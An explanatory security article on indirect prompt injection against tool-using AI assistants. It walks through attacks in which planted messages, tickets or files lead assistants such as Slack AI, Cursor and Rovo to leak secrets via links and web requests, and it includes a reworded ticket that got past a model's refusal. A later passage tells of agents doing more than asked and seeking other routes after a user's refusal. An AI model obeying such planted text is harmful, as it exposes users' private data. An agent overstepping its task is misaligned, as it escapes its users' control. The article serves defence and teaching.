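# Tool and plugin abuse in AI assistants: data theft through URL requests, code execution and messaging integrations, and how to prevent it

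## How hidden instructions can misuse an assistant's tools

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Most assistants now also have tools that let them open web pages, search a mailbox, run code or post to a chat channel. Tool abuse occurs when an outsider turns those tools against the assistant's user. The outsider can do this without an account on the assistant or access to the user's computer, by writing instructions into something the assistant will later read, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows these instructions as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Its aim is often exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who has no right to it.

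OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to answer the emails that came in overnight. One email is from an attacker, and its text misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them. The user gave the assistant access to the mailbox for a good reason, and the mail service sends the reply as it would any other, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail server.

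### How a request becomes a tool call

A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and parts of words. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once. Before each reply, the assistant's software fills this window, usually starting with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. If the assistant has looked up a page, file or email, its text goes into the same window.

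The model only emits text, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) pointed out, and another process has to act on that text to open a page or send an email. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives the values to use with it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code and sends back the result, along with everything that came before. The model can then write its answer or make another call.

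Suppose a user asks for a summary of a chat channel. The model generates a tool call naming the channel, and the software sends the request to the chat service using the access the user granted when connecting the account. The request is valid, so the service returns the messages. It has no way to check why the model made the request. The messages, no matter who wrote them, are then added to the context window that the model uses to generate its next tool call.

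OpenAI added tools of this kind to ChatGPT in March 2023 and called them plugins. It ran a web browser and a code interpreter itself, while Slack, Expedia, Zapier and others supplied plugins for their own services. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could permit prompt injection and fraudulent email. According to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024 and replaced them first with custom versions of ChatGPT and then with connectors. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. A developer puts data behind an MCP server, and any assistant with an MCP client can connect to it, so developers don't have to maintain a separate connector for each data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). OpenAI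 adopted the standard in 2025. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) counted 10,000 active MCP servers by December 2025. In August 2026 the tool calls passing through OpenAI were 98 times their January level, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). OpenAI has since renamed its connectors "apps", as TechCity reported. It now uses "plugin" for a package of apps, reusable instructions called skills, or both (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

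### Indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In most early examples, users typed something to get round a chatbot's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed that the attacker need not be the user. They defined indirect prompt injection as placing prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve. An attacker can put the prompt on a public page for a search to find, or email it to the victim.

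To test the idea, the researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. It could search, fetch a web address, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. Every tool returned prepared content, and nothing reached a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by putting instructions in a web page that was open in the browser. In one session, Bing Chat got a researcher posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then offered a link containing that name. The mock email assistant forwarded the injected text to people in the address book, much as a computer worm spreads. In another test, the model saved part of the injection in its notes, and a later session picked it up again from those notes.

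Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on models that are now old, and they did not report success rates. Injections aimed at a code-completion tool lost much of their effect inside larger programs. A more lasting observation from their work is that operations that seem only to read, such as a search or a page request, can carry information out, because a server receives the query.

Cases in commercial products soon followed. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen, from ChatGPT in April 2023 through Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack (August 2024) to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. These fixes don't make the model harder to mislead, and new routes have kept appearing. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days,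 all through the same underlying flaw, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together called ReLeak. "Zero-click" means that the victim only has to use the assistant normally.

An attacker can sometimes trigger an assistant while the victim is away. OpenAI's help page on connected apps describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, so a stranger who can send that message can start the task. The tasks pause at any action that requires the user's approval.

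It is less clear how widely criminals use the technique. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen significant adoption by attackers. Nine months later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for it, so the earlier reassurance is out of date, at least about criminals' intent to use the technique.

### Why the model cannot tell whose instructions it is reading

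Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. The attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and if the site passes it on without safeguards, the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately so that the input can never run as a command.

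Language models have no such separation. They process everything in the window the same way, by predicting the next token. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Developers try to mark the boundaries by wrapping each part of the window in role tags, special markers that label it as system text, user text or tool output. They also train the model to give the user's instructions precedence over anything in tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and recorded the model's internal activations. On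 those recordings they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role the model is assigning to a piece of text. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the tags.

Ye and colleagues then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe still registered them as user text. Across four models, the average reading for "user" stayed between 76 and 88 percent, and the reading for "tool" never passed 20 percent. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended far more on how the text sounded than on its label, which the researchers call role confusion.

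The same measurement predicts whether an attack will succeed in stealing data. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file while it summarised a web page, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time for hidden commands the probe rated least like user text, and 70 percent of the time for those it rated most like user text. The researchers could take this measurement before the model generated any tokens.

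Training against known attacks gives models limited protection. In a separate trial, a standard injection succeeded in no more than 2 percent of attempts against most of the models. When the researchers changed the form of the attack, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised what familiar attacks look like and had not learned to recognise where text comes from. The figures fit this explanation well, but the probes covered only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may work differently internally. A product's good score on familiar injections is therefore weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

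### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

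The compiler had some authority from the administrators and some from the user, but no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

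An assistant is in a similar position when it has access to the user's mail and files while reading text from strangers. The parallel is limited, however, because language models are what David C calls "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler had fixed code, so a programmer could specify which authority applied to each write. A model chooses a tool and the values to pass to it from a context window that mixes text from every source. David C concludes that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and that they should assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Defences that keep untrusted text away from the authority to act are based on this conclusion.

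### The lethal trifecta and the ways out

According to Willison, data theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He named this combination the lethal trifecta. Untrusted content here means any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered.

Theft of this kind needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it. An assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only what its user and operator wrote, the attacker's instructions never reach it. And if nothing it does is visible from outside, it cannot deliver the data even if it follows those instructions. But an assistant that cannot communicate with the outside can still do other harm, such as deleting a file or giving its user a false summary, because a stranger's text led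 it to.

In practice, the three are hard to separate. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. Willison's example of a single tool that combines all three is the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An assistant using it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had found there. MCP also encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and no single vendor can check the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid the trifecta altogether. He distrusts filters sold as catching 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can try again.

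Outside communication, the broadest of the three conditions, covers any action by the assistant that someone outside could observe. Even a web search may count, because OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps when it writes search queries. Most published attacks have used URL requests, code execution or messages. A URL that the assistant requests can contain private data, which the owner of the receiving server can read. Code that the assistant runs can open its own network connections and send out any file it can access. A chat message or email can reveal private data to everyone who can read it, and some chat services also fetch any link in a message to show a preview.

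## The Slack AI incident of August 2024

Slack is Salesforce's workplace chat service, where an organisation's members share a workspace divided into channels. Any member can find and read a public channel, but a private channel is open only to the people in it. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions about a workspace's messages, to obtain a secret from a private channel the attacker couldn't access. The attacker posted one message in a public channel, and the attack then depended on a colleague asking Slack AI a question and clicking a link.

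In the demonstration, Slack AI only wrote an answer for the person who had asked. It did not open a web page, run code or post to a channel. The case is worth studying closely because such a simple assistant leaked data, and because both companies published statements about it.

### How Slack AI found its answers

In April 2024, four months before the incident, Slack described the assistant's design in an article, *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*. Slack said it used an off-the-shelf language model and did not train it on customers' messages. For each request, Slack's software fetched the relevant messages and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model kept nothing between requests, so each answer depended on what the software had just fetched.

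Slack AI fetched only messages that the access control list allowed the person asking to open, so its search would never show anyone a result that the ordinary search box would not. Only the person who asked could see the answer. Slack also hosted the model on infrastructure it controlled, so the company supplying the model had no access to customers' data.

The ordinary search box, however, covers every public channel in the workspace, including those the user has never joined. Slack AI's search did the same, and Slack later confirmed that it intended this. This is partly why the feature is useful, since a new employee can get an answer from a channel they didn't know existed. But it also meant that Slack AI, when answering a single question, could put a private note and a message by someone the user had never met into the same context window.

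Slack checked whether the user was allowed to read each message, and in this case the user was allowed to read both. It did not check whether the author of one message should influence what the assistant did with the other. Any such search therefore combined private data and untrusted content, two parts of the lethal trifecta. The assistant could also put working links in its answers, which provided the third part, a way to communicate with the outside.

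### What PromptArmor demonstrated

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published on 20 August 2024, describes the attack using an API key as the secret. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service, much as a password lets a person in. In the test, a user had saved a key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there containing instructions for the assistant.

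The user then asked Slack AI for the key. The search returned both the user's private note and the attacker's message. The model followed the attacker's instructions and produced a fake error message with a link for logging in again. The link led to a website the attacker controlled, and the model had put the key in the address. When the user clicked the link, the browser sent the whole address to that site, where the attacker could read the key in the server's log.

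Slack displayed the link as a few words of text, so the user could see the address only by hovering over it. The attacker never saw the private channel and did not know the key when writing the message. The model supplied the key using the victim's access, which made the assistant a confused deputy.

PromptArmor also demonstrated a phishing variation, which stole nothing by itself. When a user asked for a summary of the day's messages from a particular person, such as their manager, the answer included a link to a page set up to deceive the visitor. The attacker could choose whose name would trigger the instructions, which would help in targeting an executive or someone who works closely with one.

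Both attacks required the attacker to have an account in the victim's workspace and the victim to click a link. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the research organisation MITRE still updates, specifies that the account did not need administrator rights. It divides the case into eight steps and classes planting the message as "persistence", which means keeping a foothold in a system. The message stayed in the collection that Slack AI searched, so a single post could affect anyone who later asked a matching question.

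Requiring a click made the attack harder, but later attacks have worked without one. Debian's *CVE 2025 34072* describes a 2025 flaw in Anthropic's Slack MCP server in which Slack's link previews made the request to the attacker's address.

### The missing citation

Slack AI's answers cited their source messages by number. According to PromptArmor, every message that contributed to an answer should have been cited. The answer with the stolen key cited only the user's own private channel, although the model had clearly used the attacker's message too. A suspicious victim who checked the source would therefore have found their own note. The attacker's message also did not appear on the first page of search results.

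In the phishing demonstration, the citation did point to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random. Two examples are too few to show how often a citation would be missing, but even a single missing citation means that an investigator can't rely on citations to learn what the model has read. In its current help page, *Security for AI features in Slack*, Slack says only that responses "may include" citations.

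The attacker's channel was also hard to find by chance. It had only one member, so it appeared only to people who searched for it. Any colleague could have read the planted message because the channel was public, but they had little reason to look for it. PromptArmor pointed out that large organisations accumulate more public channels than anyone can follow.

### Uploaded files

On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor first reported the problem, Slack AI began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers, as well as messages. PromptArmor had already finished its tests, but it warned that an attacker might no longer need an account in the workspace. An outsider could hide instructions in a PDF, for example as white text on a white page, and an employee who downloaded the file and uploaded it to Slack would bring the instructions into the workspace.

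PromptArmor called this "highly likely" to work but said it had not tested it. The reasoning is sound, since a model that follows instructions in a message would probably follow them in a document too. Whether it worked in Slack AI would have depended on how the software extracted and searched the text of files. PromptArmor advised administrators to use an existing setting to keep files out of Slack AI's answers until Slack had dealt with the problem. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reported that Salesforce had not answered the outlet's question about the risk from files.

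### From report to patch

PromptArmor sent Slack its first report on 14 August. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor replied with additional videos and screenshots. It also told Slack it intended to publish because of the severity of the problem and the change to files. Slack asked another question on 16 August, and PromptArmor answered the same day.

On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence in the report was insufficient. It said that the information requested in PromptArmor's first video had been in a public channel, as the reference in the answer showed, and that letting all members of a workspace search public channels was "intended behavior."

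Slack's reply described search correctly but did not address the private key or the link that leaked it. Slack's reviewers seem to have asked whether the assistant had shown someone a message they weren't entitled to see, and it hadn't. They may also have confused two demonstrations. In PromptArmor's published account, the answer containing the key cited the private channel and the phishing answer cited the public one, so a reviewer who saw a public channel cited may have been judging the phishing demonstration, which was less serious.

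PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, six days after its first report, so that customers could change their settings. Slack deployed a patch the same day and issued a statement on 21 August. According to SC Media, the statement did not name PromptArmor, and Slack did not directly confirm to the outlet that it had patched the same problem. The patch almost certainly did address that problem, because Slack said it was responding to a security researcher's 20 August blog post about Slack AI.

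PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for replying quickly and trying to understand the problem, and said the whole industry misunderstood prompt injection. Six days is a short time to assess an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Still, Slack had a patch in place on the day of publication, one day after it judged the evidence insufficient.

### How serious it was

PromptArmor wrote that an attacker could "steal anything a user puts in a private Slack channel". It argued that the API key in its test was only an example and that the attacker did not need to know what secrets a channel held. The test question also brought up other messages about API keys, so PromptArmor thought an attacker might not have to name a particular secret. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2024) agreed that the greater danger lay beyond the example, because attackers had many opportunities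 to plant text and many kinds of private information could end up in a link. He took Slack's reply of 19 August as a sign that the company did not yet understand the problem.

In its *Slack Security Update*, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data". It said it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. A spokesperson told the technology site ITPro that the patch ensured attackers could not exploit the issue, and promised to notify affected customers if Slack learned of any unauthorised access (*Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*).

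PromptArmor's evidence supports a narrower claim than that attackers could steal "anything". The company demonstrated the theft of one key, using a message written to match one question. It did not report how often the attack worked or test it on a range of secrets. For any given secret, the victim would have to ask a question that brought up both the secret and the planted message, then click a link. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI in other companies' products, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. Slack also had a commercial interest in playing it down.

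Slack described the conditions accurately, but they are less restrictive than its wording suggests. Every employee has an account in the workspace, and so does an intruder who has taken over an employee's login. Private channels are meant to keep information from some of these people. PromptArmor cited earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, Electronic Arts and Twitter as a reason to take insiders seriously.

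The word "phish" is also misleading. In ordinary phishing, the victim has to type a password into a false page, which leaves a moment to notice that something is wrong. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, the link already contained the secret, and clicking it sent the secret to the attacker. Training employees never to enter a password on an unfamiliar page would not have helped. The link also appeared in the company's own assistant, in reply to the user's own question, so people had less reason to be wary of it than of an email from a stranger. Nobody measured how many users would have clicked.

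Slack's statement that it had no evidence of unauthorised access is only partly reassuring. Slack said in April 2024 that it did not store the assistant's search answers on disk, so it may have had no copies of past answers to check for suspicious links. The stolen data would have travelled from the victim's browser to the attacker's server, outside Slack's systems. Slack could have searched public channels for any planted messages that had not been deleted, but it did not say whether it had done so. No victim appears in the published accounts. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), treats the case as a plausible future harm because the patch came before any documented damage. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

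### What Slack has said about the repair

Slack did not publish what its patch changed. It might have removed links from answers, restricted where they could lead, changed which messages the search returned, or given the model new instructions. Restricting links would be a much stronger fix than new instructions, because it works whatever the model has read, while an attacker may get past instructions by rewording the message. Slack also did not say whether the patch covered uploaded files or whether it had tested the patch against other forms of the attack. PromptArmor's account contains no test of the patched product.

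This silence has led to some confusion. A few months later, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SecAlign* that the attack worked against the "current" Slack AI. They were relying on PromptArmor's demonstration, which predated the patch, so their remark is not evidence that the patch failed. No published test shows whether the patch stops the attack.

Slack has since described its protections in general terms. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) lists measures including validation of the assistant's output and URL filtering to reduce the risk of phishing. Slack repeated both in *How Slack Keeps MCP Secure* (June 2026), a post about connecting its assistant, now called Slackbot, to outside services. In what appears to be a later version, Slack replaced "URL filtering" with "special handling for AI-generated URLs to prevent phishing attacks". It kept "output format validation"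 and added that it selects and arranges the model's context in ways meant to reduce prompt injection.

The wording about AI-generated URLs is the closest Slack has come to describing a control on the route PromptArmor used, and it shows that Slack now treats an address written by the model as a risk in itself. But Slack does not say what the special handling is. Checking links against a list of known phishing sites would miss a site that an attacker registered the day before, while an allow-list would block it. "Output format validation" is vaguer still. It presumably means checking that an answer has the expected structure, and an answer with a correctly formed link could pass such a check while carrying a secret.

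Slack's content safety filters would be less relevant to an attack like this one. Slack said in December 2025 that these filters analyse users' queries for prompt injection and other abuse. A filter that checks only the query would have found nothing wrong in PromptArmor's test, because the victim asked a harmless question and the malicious text came from the search results.

Slackbot can also reach more than Slack AI could in 2024. It can retrieve a design file, a support ticket, a contract and customer records in a single conversation, although Slack says that tools able to write or delete will need the user's confirmation for each action. More sources give outsiders more places to leave text for the assistant to read. Slack says these connections extend its existing security model and do not create a new attack surface. That is a reasonable description of permissions, since each request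 goes out under the user's own account, but permissions also worked as intended in 2024.

### Where a control would have stopped it

An attack with several steps fails if any one of them fails. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should therefore place defences along the whole course of an attack instead of concentrating on the injection. They compare recent attacks to malware that goes through as many as seven stages, including one in which the attacker overcomes the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The Slack attack was simpler because the assistant wrote links in normal use, so the attacker had no refusal to overcome.

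Some of the possible controls are much more reliable than others. SecAlign, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains the model itself on many inputs containing injected instructions, teaching it to prefer responses that answer the real request over ones that obey the injection. After this training, simple handwritten injections failed every time. The strongest attack they tried, in which a program with full access to the model searched for effective wording, still succeeded 8 percent of the time against a small model from Meta. The same kind of attack succeeded more than half the time against an earlier defence. Even a low success rate leaves a risk, however, because an attacker who can post in a public channel can keep trying.

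Ordinary software can check links after the model has finished writing. Slack AI could have shown addresses as plain text, or allowed links only to destinations on a list. The key would then have stayed on the victim's screen even if the model had followed the planted message completely, unless the victim copied the address into a browser by hand. The drawback is that users lose a few useful links.

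Changing what the search returns would reduce the assistant's usefulness more. Slack could have excluded public channels the user had not joined from any answer that drew on private messages, but finding information in those channels is one of the reasons to have the assistant. The table below lists the steps of PromptArmor's main demonstration with a control for each.

| Step | Control that would have broken it | Limit of the control |
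|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts instructions in a new public channel | Leave channels with a single member out of the assistant's search | The attacker can post in a busier channel, where colleagues are more likely to notice |
| The search puts the planted message and the private key in one context window | Leave out unjoined public channels when an answer draws on private messages | Loses useful answers, and does not cover channels the victim has joined |
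| The model follows the planted instructions | Train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, as Chen and colleagues did | Lowers the success rate without bringing it to zero |
| The answer contains a working link with the key in its address | Remove links, or allow only listed destinations, in software outside the model | Must cover every form in which the application can display or load an address |
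| The victim clicks without seeing where the link leads | Show the full address and ask for confirmation before opening it | Depends on the victim's attention |
| The browser sends the address to the attacker's server | Egress control on the company's network and devices | Misses personal devices and connections outside the company's control |
| The answer does not cite the planted message | Have the software, not the model, record every message it retrieves | Helps an investigation afterwards but does not prevent the theft |

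## Listing and limiting what the assistant can read, send and change

The Slack AI attack worked because one session combined capabilities that were each permitted separately. Anyone hardening an assistant therefore needs to list everything it can read and do, to find out which combinations it allows.

### Making the inventory

The inventory has three lists: untrusted inputs, private sources and exits. An exit is any action by the assistant that an outsider could observe and that could therefore carry data out. The reviewer asks who could have written or altered each text the assistant can read, and who could see each action it can take, including the owner of any server that receives a request. An item such as a mailbox can go on more than one list.

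Suppose a company gives its support staff an assistant with these abilities:

| List | Item | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Support tickets | Any customer can write one |
| Untrusted inputs | Web pages | Anyone can publish one |
| Private sources | Internal documents | Only staff may read them |
| Private sources | Billing records | Only staff may read them |
| Exits | Opening a web address | The site's owner receives the address |
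| Exits | Running code in a sandbox with network access | The code can contact outside servers |
| Exits | Posting in a chat channel shared with a supplier | The supplier's staff can read the post |
| Exits | Replying on a ticket | The customer reads the reply |

A path for stealing data combines one input, one private source and one exit from the lists. Two inputs, two private sources and four exits therefore make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 paths. Closing the code sandbox's network removes one exit and the four paths that use it, leaving 12. Removing web pages instead would eliminate one of the two inputs, and with it eight paths.

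The count shows how many paths each restriction removes, but it doesn't measure risk, because some paths are much easier to use than others and an attacker needs only one. The count falls to zero only when one of the lists is empty.

The lists should cover one session at a time, meaning everything that can share a context window. If the assistant reads web pages in one session and billing records in another, there is no path between them unless something carries text from one session to the other. Saved notes can do this, as Greshake and colleagues showed with their mock assistant. A reviewer should therefore treat the assistant's memory as untrusted input if the assistant could have written to it after reading a stranger's text.

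OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security managers to judge severity by an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In one example, an agent reads sensitive customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits that route, but the data can still leave by any other route that needs no approval.

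### Inputs that reviewers overlook

Support tickets are easy to leave off the list of untrusted inputs because staff read them inside a company system. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the security firm Cato Networks, demonstrated the risk in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*. They used Jira Service Management, an Atlassian product in which outside customers submit tickets through a web portal and support engineers answer them.

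In Cato's demonstration, an outsider submitted a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer had an AI model process it through Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data that the outsider should not have seen, and wrote it back into the ticket. The attacker needed no access to the MCP server. A reviewer who listed only emails and web requests as ways to send data out would have missed the risk of writing to the ticket. Cato published a single demonstration without a success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it would work.

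In August 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described a longer route, this time to software developers. Many companies automatically copy requests from Zendesk, a customer-support service, into Jira, so anyone who emails the support address can create a Jira ticket. A developer who has connected Jira to Cursor, an AI code editor, may then ask Cursor to deal with the ticket without knowing that an outsider wrote it.

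Cursor's model refused the researcher's first attempts to have it collect secrets, but complied after the researcher reworded the ticket, and found a credential in the developer's code. Zenity described sending the credential out through a web request or a comment on the ticket, which a two-way connection could copy back to Zendesk. In another test, the model located dummy cloud credentials outside the project folder, although the External-File Protection setting was on. The researcher had switched off automatic running as a precaution, so the last request did not go out.

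Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to review each MCP server and use only those that access trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. Jira is a reputable product and its MCP server worked correctly, so finding the problem required asking where Jira's tickets came from. Zenity Labs therefore recommends tracing every MCP server's data sources and checking whether any start in an outside system.

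In a note to customers, Atlassian calls using MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". It advises them to grant minimal access, require clear approvals before any change, vet the source of every tool and log what the AI does. These measures are sensible, but Atlassian's examples of where an attacker might hide a command are a document and a web page, so a customer following the note could easily overlook commands hidden in tickets.

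### Exits that a setting leaves open

A reviewer who trusts the name of a setting can also miss a way for data to leave. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. The user uploaded a file that contained hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then opened the attacker's web address with the contents of tickets and internal documents attached, without asking for approval. PromptArmor noted that an outside support ticket could also have carried the instructions.

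The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting left on the separate tool that opens search results. An administrator listing the ways data could get out would therefore have been wrong to rule out web requests just because web search was off. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and published its findings on 5 August, when the flaw was still unfixed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Atlassian had fixed a different Rovo flaw on 8 July, one that an attacker could trigger with a link. To guard against the attack through files and tickets, customers could only limit which apps and groups used Rovo.

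The assistant's actual tool list is a better guide than its settings screen, but each MCP server supplies the names and descriptions of its own tools, and no central authority checks them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could sort tools by their consequences, such as sending, deleting or spending. On 100 tools that the model had not seen, many of them deliberately ambiguous, it agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90 percent of the time and matched their full set of labels 69 percent of the time. The reviewers also worked from the descriptions without running the tools, so even perfect agreement would not have shown what the tools do. Software like this can produce a first draft of an inventory, but someone still has to check the tools that matter.

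### The Rule of Two

Once the lists exist, the designer has to decide what to cut. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta and partly on a security policy from Chromium, the open-source browser project. Meta names three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
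- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent working on its own may have at most two of these in one session, so one of the three lists in the inventory must be empty. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the designer must supply another reliable check. The support assistant fails this test even with its sandbox closed, because 12 of its 16 paths remain.

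Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. The designer could remove A, untrusted input, by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders. However, an attacker may take over a friend's account, or the friend may forward a stranger's text. Removing B, access to private data, would leave the assistant without the user's mail, so it suits little beyond a test environment. For most real mailboxes, the practical option is to restrict C, the ability to act or send, by letting the assistant send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

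The best choice depends on the job. The travel assistant in Meta's example has to read the web and know the traveller's details, so it asks for confirmation before booking anything and doesn't open web addresses it has constructed itself. A research agent that fills in forms on arbitrary websites gets a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's production systems reads only material from authors the company has approved.

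An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It might browse the public web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Any malicious instructions it picked up on the web are still in its context window, but it can no longer send out what it reads. The change has to be one-way, because restoring communication later would give the agent all three properties at once.

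Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file. The rule therefore also covers sabotage. This makes the definition of a "sensitive system" important. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete records has only properties A and C if the designer considers the records unimportant, but all three if the designer considers them sensitive. Meta adds that the rule does not replace least privilege.

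### Least privilege for connectors

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A connector usually gets access through a token, a string that software presents to a service in place of a password. Each token carries scopes, named permissions such as reading a channel's history. An administrator can narrow this access by limiting the scopes, issuing a separate token for every user, granting read and write access separately, and approving each connector before anyone uses it.

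Slack's guidance on scopes is a useful model, except in how it treats posting. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* recommends sorting scopes into those the organisation always allows, those that need approval and those it restricts to its most trusted internal apps. Reading a channel's history needs approval, while posting a message is always allowed because Slack considers it low-risk. That is reasonable for an app that posts reminders, but an assistant that has read private channels and strangers' messages can leak data by posting, so its permission to post should get the same review as its permission to read.

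A token for each user prevents one employee from reading another's files through a shared account, but it doesn't stop indirect prompt injection. In Cato's demonstration, the model had permission to read whatever the support engineer could read. An assistant that summarises tickets should therefore have less access than the engineer who uses it. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one service.

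Separate write permissions limit what an attacker can change, but they are less effective against data theft, since even a search query can carry data out. An administrator who approves a "read-only" connector to an outside company has still given the assistant a way to send data to that company.

An update can also give an approved read-only connector a tool that can make changes, so OpenAI advises administrators to keep new tools disabled until someone has reviewed them. It recommends testing tools together as well as individually, because access to sensitive data is much more dangerous when the assistant also has a tool that can send data out.

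Even careful permissions can allow actions that nobody requested. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners whose agents also did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. When a user refused an agent's request, the agent looked for another way to do the task, as its designers intended. Blocking one method may therefore lead an agent to try another, whether or not an attacker is involved.

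### Slackbot's connections to other services

Slack applied many of these measures in the Slackbot MCP client, which it released on 18 June 2026 to connect Slackbot to outside services (Slack, 2026). The client connects only to remote servers over an encrypted web connection and never starts a program on the user's device. A malicious server therefore can't use Slackbot to run code there, though it still receives whatever Slackbot sends it.

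Slack described three steps required to connect each MCP server. First, the developer lists the server's address in the app's configuration and requests a special scope for MCP. An administrator then reviews the domains the app would contact and decides whether to approve the app. A server on a different domain needs a new approval. Finally, each user connects their own account, which for most outside services creates a token that an administrator can revoke. The first release enabled only read tools, so the confirmation Slack promised for each write did not yet apply.

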